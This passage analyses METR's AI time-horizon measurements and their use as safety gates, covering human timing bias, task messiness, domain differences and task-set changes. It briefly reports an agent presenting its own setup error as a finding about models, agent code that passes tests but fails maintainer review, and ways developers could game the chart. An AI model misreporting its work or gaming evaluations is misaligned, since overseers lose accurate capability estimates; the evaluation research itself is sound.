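Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If someone gives up after five hours, the attempt can count as evidence that the task takes that person more than five hours. This probably overcorrects, because METR's pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon tasks they could have finished. The adjustment for noise lowers horizons. Applying both adjustments to Opus 4.6 would put its horizon between about 9 and 13 hours, close to the published 12, although nobody designed them to be combined in this way.

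ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. Suppose the people timed on eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks, so an eight-hour task would take the slower group 16 hours. If the best AI horizon rose from one hour to eight in a year, METR would count three doublings, or one every four months. Using the slower group's times, it would count four, or one every three months.

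Forecasters now rely mostly on the trend of the last year or two. One extra doubling would affect that trend much more than the trend since GPT-2, because the recent period contains far fewer doublings than the roughly 14 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6.

This bias could exist even if METR assigned people to tasks at random. METR uses only the times of people who succeed, so the listed time for an easy task reflects nearly the whole group, while the time for a hard task may reflect only the strongest people. This bias would hide some of the growth in horizons. Overlong estimates for the longest tasks would exaggerate that growth, and the public data do not show which error is larger.

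### Newcomers and people who know the code

METR's completion times are for skilled people who are new to the project. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with outside contractors on five recent bugs and requested changes from one of METR's own code repositories. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast. One bug, a missing file that stopped a program from running, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A change to a statistical procedure took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed corrections before the maintainers would accept it.

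Kwa and colleagues also gave these jobs to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. All three failed the 20-minute change on every attempt. Like the contractors, an AI agent starts without knowing the project, so it makes sense that a newcomer's time better predicts what it can do.

This gap matters for a threshold based on replacing a company's own researchers, because they know their code well. If the gap were the same for long projects, a horizon of 167 contractor hours would equal only 9 to 33 hours of a maintainer's work. Reaching a horizon of a maintainer's full month would then take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the recent pace.

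The real delay is probably shorter. The sample is only five jobs from one repository, and all of them are short. A newcomer to a month-long project has time to learn the code, so the gap should narrow. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone partly because new employees often become useful at about that point. An AI with a one-month horizon might learn a project in the same way.

Differences in how well people know the code can also distort the doubling time. The human times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from public software projects, are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. On that set, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the SWE-bench estimates were especially low relative to contractors' times on the easiest tasks. This made weak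 models look weaker than they were and progress look faster, which may explain part of the gap between the two doubling times.

### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

Human completion times, even if estimated perfectly, are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In an October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian test this by first estimating how hard each task is for AI without using the human times. The simplest version gives each AI a single ability score and each task a single difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. A task that only the strongest AIs pass gets a high difficulty score.

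The next step is to plot difficulty against human time and fit a spline, which is a flexible smooth curve. METR's standard method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. The spline allows difficulty to rise faster in some ranges than in others, but never to fall. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model estimates the difficulties and the curve together, and allows for similarities between tasks in the same family.

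Human completion time predicts difficulty well overall on METR's software tasks, but difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. For some models with horizons in this range, new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

Part of the explanation may be that short tasks involve a lot of reading. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Reading slows people down much more than it slows an AI, so two tasks of different lengths could contain about the same amount of work that is hard for a model.

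Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' ability scores without converting them to hours. After a simple rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the improved horizons from the spline did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of task length. This supports the evidence for rapid progress, but it makes a threshold in hours a less literal measure of how long a task AIs can complete.

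The analysis covers only the tasks METR chose, and human effort does not predict AI success on every set of tasks. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI test, is made up of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A higher price should usually mean more hours of work, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate. A main contributor to METR's original paper wrote in January 2026 that he still did not know why.

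### Comparing AI with human success rates

Requiring a fixed 50% success rate may hold AIs to a higher standard than people meet, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines an AI's horizon as the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as a person. This is the task length at which METR's fitted success curves for the AI and for people cross.

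GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, while people succeeded half the time on tasks of 98 minutes. People's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so they overtook GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. That length is GPT-5's horizon if the horizon is defined as the point where people overtake the model.

If h and β are the 50% horizon and slope of each curve, they cross at a task length t given by

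log t = (β_AI log h_AI − β_human log h_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and small errors change the result enormously. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope was about 50% steeper than the human one, and the two curves crossed at a little over seven hours. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was only about 5% steeper, which put the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking this number literally.

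The human success rates are also unreliable, because METR's testers had good reasons to give up. On the fitted curve, the testers succeeded at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would have succeeded at 50% of them, Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below Codex-Max's 39. A developer using this measure could not tell which model was closer to its threshold.

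The assumed human success rate affects the essay's forecast less than it affects its horizons. The essay projected that AI would overtake people at every task length in September 2026 if the human success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%, in December 2026 if it was 50%, and in April 2027 if it was 80%. But these dates assume a curve that rises to infinity. A commenter objected that the slopes of earlier models showed no consistent movement towards the human slope, and suspected that Opus 4.5's huge horizon came partly from failures on tasks that should have been easy for it. Such failures flatten a model's curve, so a model can get a longer horizon on this measure by becoming less reliable at simple tasks.

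The comparison is still more relevant than a fixed success rate to a company deciding whether to replace its researchers with AI. To make it usable, METR would need to pay people to keep working on long tasks until they finished, and record how often they still failed.

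## Messy tasks and real work

Timing tasks perfectly would reveal little about real jobs if the tasks were unlike those jobs. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which usually involves other people and results that no program can score. Messiness refers to the features of real work that clean tasks lack, including unclear goals, slow feedback and results that are hard to check. A developer can correct for messiness once if it only divides every horizon by a constant factor, such as ten, but the correction has to keep growing if agents also improve more slowly at messy work.

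### The sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 ways in which real jobs tend to be harder for an AI than test tasks of the same length. Six concern the agent's surroundings. A job is messier if it uses up a limited resource, changes while the agent is working, requires real-time coordination, is hard to restart, allows irreversible mistakes, or involves an opponent who exploits weak play.

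Five more factors concern the goal and the feedback. The task may need a person to score it, or may not define success exactly. The agent may have no way to check its work or to tell what would have happened if it had acted differently, and its solution may also have to work in cases nobody mentioned. The remaining factors are that the task comes from real life, that the situation is new, that the agent has to look for information it was not given, and that it has to modify itself or improve its own abilities.

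The researchers counted how many of the 16 messiness factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so no task in METR's set was as messy as the research that developers hope to automate.

Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Each additional messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. Given the slopes METR measured in 2025, a fall from 50% to 42% means the 50% horizon is about 30% shorter, a loss of roughly two months of progress at the recent doubling time. If the effect kept adding up, five extra factors would shorten the horizon more than sixfold, and ten would shorten it about fortyfold. Nobody has tested that, because even the messiest task in the set falls well short of ten factors above the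 average.

Kwa and colleagues compared progress on messier and tidier tasks between 2023 and 2025. Success rates started lower on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau. This is the earliest evidence that messiness lowers performance by a fixed amount without slowing progress, but it covers only two years of models and a narrow range of messiness.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the 2025 paper, quotes the researchers on how little messiness their tasks involved. Few of the longer tasks required an agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalized a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks is more expensive. The test environments mostly did not change until the agent acted. None of the tasks involved a conversation with a person, but most projects that last months require collaboration, so it is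 unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. An agent with that horizon might need a manager's feedback every week, as an employee would, or none at all.

### Code that passes the tests

Agents can score better under automatic scoring than under human review. METR found in follow-up work that performance "drops substantially" when people assess the whole result.

In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to use. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and code that was hard to maintain. METR estimated that fixing a solution that had passed would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

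In March 2026, METR reported a larger experiment using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from public software projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for that inconsistency, METR estimated that the maintainers would have accepted about half of the AI fixes.

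If reviewers rejected half of an agent's passing work at every task length, they would accept 40% of its work at its published 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon, measured by reviewer acceptance, would then be shorter than its published 80% horizon. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because, unlike human developers, they could not revise their code after the review.

The experiment also offers weak evidence of slower growth. The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic score and rose more slowly, by 9.6 points a year. METR considered the difference in growth only suggestive. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing trends, since the same gain in horizon adds more points in the middle of the success curve than near either end.

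### Cost and judgement in the November 2026 update

METR's update of November 2026 tested longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones that take a person the same time. Doubling times were similar for both groups, so the costlier tasks again seem to reduce the time horizon by a fixed proportion. Agents also did worse than human experts on work where feedback was slow or unclear.

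One of the judgement tasks was designing new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using, or if the harsher judgement was about a different group of designs. A developer can't conclude from these reports that models have stopped improving at this work or that they can take it over.

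In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither a verbal rating nor a single comparison like this can yield a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

Agents do much better on work that is easy to check. METR reviewed agents inside AI companies in early 2026 and found that they completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. Its examples were reimplementing existing programs, finding security flaws and making code faster. The same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

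Agents can complete some well-specified projects that exceed their measured horizon. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a large game to run on another system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' horizons suggested. METR put the best 50% horizon at about 12 hours at the time. Apparently, a precise specification and a working original to compare with can matter more than a task's length, so METR's number is too low for some kinds of work and too high for others.

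### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents inside OpenAI completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. These were tasks that OpenAI's researchers had delegated in the course of their work, not tasks selected because a computer could score them.

On METR's success curve, a 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The best models in METR's November update had 50% horizons of about 40 hours, around 17 times as long. Part of the gap may come from comparing the best models from any company with the ones OpenAI's researchers were using.

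Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Agents are supposed to be best at programming, so the difference between tidy and messy tasks is not simply the difference between code and other work. Programming can also be messy when it involves a large existing system that has to stay fast and reliable.

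These differences make the rise from 23% to 46% hard to interpret, because researchers also changed what they delegated. For example, if an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on inference jobs, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% when monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated work to three fifths.

The change could equally hide progress, because people hand over more ambitious jobs as they learn to trust an agent, which lowers the success rate. In September, OpenAI described its agents as taking on more complex tasks while also succeeding more often. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI did, removes only part of this effect, because jobs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

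An agent can also succeed only because a person steps in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in data OpenAI published in September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An autonomy threshold concerns what a model can do alone, so a developer should use the unassisted success rate for it, even if interventions matter little to a researcher who wants the job finished.

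### Epoch AI's own office work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs to the standard it expects of them. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), six leading models attempted five kinds of regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded the results against a list of requirements that human work would also have to meet.

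Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer drew a simple one.

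Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Epoch AI removed the task of drawing a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of October's two leaders. None met the employee standard, even though the two newest were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

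Hong and colleagues note that the requirements the models meet may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. An all-or-nothing standard also makes progress look abrupt. If a job had 20 independent requirements and an agent met each of them 95% of the time, it would complete the job in 36% of attempts. At 99%, it would complete the job in 82% of attempts. A small rise in an agent's average score could therefore take it from usually failing a job to usually finishing it, which would give a developer little warning.

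### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam argues that horizons based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work, and that the exaggeration is growing. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which favors clearly defined work. Naam compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. By this measure, the forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times too long.

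Naam's largest ratios compare the best model available on 1 September 2026 with the same company data. That model's reconstructed 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's published success rates support the 12-minute figure, because a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, combined with the slope of 0.6 that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

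In an addendum, Naam answers the objection that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting ECI scores into METR horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it falls in a range where METR's older task set was unreliable. METR's November result allows a rough check. If 80% horizons are still four to ten times shorter than 50% horizons, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, or 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A ratio of 33 is therefore plausible, but 133 is probably too high. The larger ratio is about four times the smaller because it compares OpenAI's work with a stronger model.

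Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google at real work. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this, and criticizes the company's redactions to METR's study of research there. A lead could make the gap smaller at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot confirm it. The objection matters for a gate because a developer needs the discount for its own models and work, and another company's figure may be badly wrong.

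The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest mathematically. Researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could do, such as fixing a fault that does not exist or getting a result from an idea that does not work. METR removes such tasks from its set when it finds them. If a share q of delegated tasks is impossible, an agent that passes a fraction p of the possible ones passes only (1 − q)p overall. The table shows the effect on an agent whose 50% horizon on possible tasks is 12 hours and whose slope is 1.

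| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 10% | 9.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 15% | 8.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| 19% | 7.4 hours | 9 minutes |
| 20% | 7.2 hours | none |

If a modest share of tasks were impossible, that could thus explain most of a twentyfold gap at an 80% success rate while barely affecting the horizon at 50%. It could not explain the seventeenfold gap at 50%, so much of the difference between benchmarks and work must have another cause. Naam's choice of 80% makes the gap look larger and more certain than it is, although a company that wants to stop checking its agents' work needs a high success rate.

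### A fixed discount or slower growth

The gap stays the same size only if horizons on real work double as fast as those on METR's tasks. Naam says they do not, citing the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October 2026.

OpenAI's success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which corresponds to 1.5 doublings of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1 and 2.5 doublings if it is 0.6. The doubling time is therefore between 2.8 and 4.6 months, within METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months for its own tasks. Changes in what researchers delegated could have produced some of this growth, but the data contain no evidence that progress at a 50% success rate was slower on real work than on METR's tasks.

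Both findings could be true. Agents may have become better at long jobs while still failing some short ones, which would flatten the success curve and slow the growth of the 80% horizon. A shift towards harder requests would have a similar effect. A constant share of impossible tasks shortens the measured 80% horizon by a constant factor, so it does not slow growth. But if that share rose from 15% to 19%, the 80% horizon in the table would fall fivefold, cancelling more than eight months of progress at METR's recent doubling time. Four months of data from one company cannot distinguish slower improvement in the models from a small change in the tasks people give them.

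Better evidence for slower growth comes from comparing kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. If horizons on those tasks still doubled every seven months while METR's doubled every 3.6, the ratio of METR's horizons to theirs would double about every seven and a half months.

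The evidence so far is consistent with a roughly fixed discount for software and research tasks with a usable result, at a success rate near 50%. Results from Kwa and colleagues' messier tasks, the costlier tasks in the November update and OpenAI's delegated work all support this, though each source has different weaknesses. For work that depends on judgement, nobody has a trend good enough to support either view. Models have improved at designing evaluations, but the rating scale does not show whether the gap between this skill and their programming is narrowing or widening.

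The difference matters a great deal for a gate. Suppose the danger begins when an agent can do a working month of real research at a 50% success rate. That threshold is about six and a quarter doublings from OpenAI's horizon of just over two hours in October 2026. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, they reach it in late summer 2028, about 15 months after METR's projection crosses 167 hours. If they double only every seven months, they reach it in mid-2030.

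If time horizons on real work stay seventeen times shorter than on METR's tasks, the developer could keep the gate and raise its threshold to about 2,800 hours on those tasks. No existing task set can measure a horizon that long, so the developer would have to rely on a projection or test real work directly. If horizons on real work grow more slowly than on METR's tasks, any such conversion would be out of date within months, and the developer would need a separate trend for the work it is worried about.

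Neither correction should apply automatically to every danger. METR includes finding security flaws among the activities where progress is easy to verify, and agents already do days or weeks of such work. A developer that divided its models' horizon by seventeen before assessing that ability would underestimate them and warn too late.

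## How the choice of domain and test suite changes the trend

A model has a different task horizon for each kind of work. According to METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A developer that sets a gate in hours must therefore decide which kind of work the hours refer to. Even within programming, replacing some of the test tasks changes both the horizons and their doubling time.

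### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine benchmarks, using scores that others had published. The benchmarks included competitive programming, mathematics contests, graduate-level science questions, computer use, questions about videos, and driving.

The human times were often rough estimates. For OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, METR divided the length of recorded human demonstrations by 0.72, the share of tasks that people completed, to allow for time lost on failures. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed his own attempts at 28 problems. For driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over from Tesla's software as success on a one-hour task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied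 by ln 2 (about 0.69).

Multiple-choice questions needed a change to the success curve, because a model can pass by guessing:

p = c + (1 − c) σ(β(log h − log t))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/4 for a question with four options. As before, h is the horizon, t is the human time and β is the slope.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. For these benchmarks, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, at which doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

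The shortcut works less well when the true slope differs from the assumed one. Suppose an agent passes 90% of ten-minute tasks. At METR's assumed slope, its horizon is about two hours. If doubling a task's length instead divides the agent's odds of success by four, its horizon is only 30 minutes. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, the true slope was much steeper than the assumed one, and the shortcut made progress look faster than it was.

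The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this group, with a doubling time of about four months since 2024. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

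According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, the typical OSWorld task takes a person about 112 seconds, and the best systems in 2025 completed little more than 40% of the benchmark's tasks. The same essay points out that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. In a sample of failed OSWorld attempts, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, a problem that better tools might fix quickly. But METR had too few benchmarks with short horizons to tell whether domains that lag behind usually catch up.

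The similar growth rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. People tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect models to acquire soon, which METR warns could bias its comparison towards fields where AI is improving quickly. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of these benchmarks test.

### When length does not predict difficulty

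A task horizon means little if longer tasks are no harder for a model. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length reduced the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put the model's 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, although nobody had tested it on videos nearly that long. Much of a long video might be irrelevant to the question, so METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which lists how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Even the length of the necessary footage had little or no relationship with success. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many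 steps to answer as one about a short video.

The link between how long a task takes experts and how often models succeed at it can weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, weaker models did worse on questions that took experts longer. The strongest models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so METR could not measure those models' horizons reliably.

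This problem also occurs in programming. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, price does not predict success, so there is no meaningful "price horizon". METR suggests tracking the share of the total payment that a model earns instead. A developer worried about a skill with no meaningful horizon would likewise need a threshold in another unit, such as a success rate.

### Inferring human times from model results

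Timing people on every new benchmark is expensive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, instead estimate human times from the pattern of AI successes and failures. They collected results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, and modelled the chance of success as

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On METR's tasks, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, and this relationship accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. A task three units harder than a one-hour task would therefore have an estimated human time of about eleven and a half hours, even if no person had tried it.

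Liu and colleagues checked the method on SWE-bench Verified, whose bug fixes come with rough human time ranges. Their estimates matched those ranges better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles with recorded human times, 92% of the estimates were within a factor of two, but this excludes the puzzles that no model solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated from those results. The method gave a doubling time of about six months and a 50% horizon of about two hours for the best models they tested.

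This agrees with METR's long-run trend, but the agreement is only partly independent because BRIDGE takes its scale from METR's human times. BRIDGE also assumes that tasks of equal difficulty for AI take people equally long, so it cannot reveal a gap between fields. If most models fail a two-minute computer task, the method could estimate that the task takes a person hours. The large gap METR found for computer use would then vanish, even though no model had improved. BRIDGE is more useful for adding tasks in fields where task length has already predicted difficulty for AI.

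### How new tasks changed METR's own trend

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of software tasks, TH1, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. The new tasks came from HCAST, METR's existing collection, and had passed quality checks only after the original paper. METR estimated horizons on both sets for some of the same models:

| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
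|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The change in the trend since 2024 means that horizons grow about seventeenfold a year instead of about tenfold. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun the three oldest models and used their old estimates.

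Most of the faster AI progress that *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats as the most relevant news in this update was already visible on the old tasks, which gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The doubling time fell further, to 89 days, because METR measured the same period again with different tasks and a slightly different selection of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR also changed its testing software at the same time, but this had little effect.

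The large drops for GPT-4 may have another cause. Its horizons lie between two and thirty minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. A model's success curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in its results can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Task horizons would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to the 167-hour threshold in 13.6 months at a doubling time of 109 days, or 11.1 months at 89 days, so the choice of task set moves the crossing date by two and a half months. It also changed the doubling time by 19%, more than any of the other ways of treating human times that ErnestScribbler tried.

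### Five research tasks and Opus 4.6

Anyone can read 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, along with their solutions: one SWAA question, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench research problems. The public versions include a request that developers not train on them. In March 2026, METR recalculated every horizon without these tasks to check whether they had improved the models' results.

Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of RE-Bench. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed four of the five RE-Bench problems in at most half of its runs. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time, including one about training a chat model that Opus 4.5 had never passed, and the fourth in 86% of runs.

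Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, and RE-Bench consists of such problems. METR therefore thinks the scores are probably legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

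Using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice, and at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have delayed the projected crossing date by almost three months. Also applying METR's correction for errors in the human task times lowers the horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

### Can developers game the chart?

Critics argue that a developer could raise its models' horizons without making the models much better at anything else. The paper that introduced HCAST describes the topic of each task, and many of the longer tasks are machine learning jobs or hacking contests. A developer could write or buy thousands of similar exercises and train a model on them. It might do this even if it didn't care about METR's chart, because programming is one of the main things its customers pay for.

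METR acknowledges this difficulty. Any task that a computer can score can also be used for training, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do.

Having few tasks makes the problem worse. In 2025, the best models' horizons passed through the range from one to four hours, where TH1 had only 14 tasks. That range covers two doublings, so if the tasks are evenly spread and count equally, each additional task a model solves lengthens its horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. Solving four more tasks lengthens it by almost half.

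The topics of the tasks within a given range of lengths matter too. The fitted curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at just under an hour, even though the model passed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours. It passed none of the six that took two to four hours, most of which were hacking contests. A different six could have given it a noticeably longer horizon.

METR has several answers to these criticisms. It keeps most of its tasks private and tests open models only through providers that agree not to store the data. It argues that a problem at one task length has little effect on the slope of the long-run trend, because task lengths range over a factor of about 10,000. It also sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last. The comparison across fields also found fast exponential growth on benchmarks that METR did not design.

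Keeping tasks private prevents memorization, but developers can still train on similar exercises, and removing the public tasks would not reveal this. The other benchmarks are weak evidence against such training because most are also easy to score automatically, so developers can train for them in the same way. METR's argument about the slope is convincing for the trend since 2019, but a gate depends mainly on the newest model and the last year or two of growth, where a few tasks have much more influence.

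A model trained heavily on machine learning engineering really is better at it, so its longer horizon on those tasks is not false. If the danger is automated AI research, that training brings the danger closer. But the longer horizon is not evidence of equal progress in untested work. A developer bound by a gate might instead prefer a task set on which its models do badly, because a longer horizon would oblige it to act sooner.

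### Which horizon should count for a gate

A gate should use the horizon for the type of work that the danger requires. A horizon that combines different fields depends heavily on the mix of tasks and may not describe what the model can do in any of them. For example, suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours for programming and six minutes for operating a computer, with a slope of 1 for both. If the task set is split equally between the two fields, the combined horizon is one hour. If three quarters of the tasks are programming, it is just over five hours.

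If a dangerous project needs several skills and an agent cannot work around any of them, its weakest skill determines when the project becomes possible. METR makes a similar point about automating AI research, which may depend on the last skills that models acquire. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a skill with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 19 to 24 months behind. That is a long delay to rely on, especially since an agent can sometimes work around its weakness. For example, an agent that clicks in the wrong place might use written commands instead, or pay a person to do the clicking. Until a developer has tested such alternatives, it is safer to use the horizon from the stronger domain.

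When the task set changes, a threshold of 40 hours on the old tasks may not be equivalent to 40 hours on the new ones. A developer can estimate the conversion by running the same models on both. For the five strongest models in METR's comparison, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons on TH1.1 were 1.23 times as long as on TH1 (geometric mean). A threshold of 40 hours on TH1 would therefore become about 49 hours on TH1.1. Opus 4.5 alone would give 44 hours, and GPT-5 alone would give 62. Using the two GPT-4 models would put the threshold below 40 hours, so the conversion should rely on models whose ability is close to the threshold.

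This method works only for models that both task sets can measure. METR says TH1.1 is unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't be compared near 167 hours with TH2, the longer set that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. A developer that had set its threshold on TH1.1 would have to assume that the conversion measured on weaker models still held at ten times their horizon.

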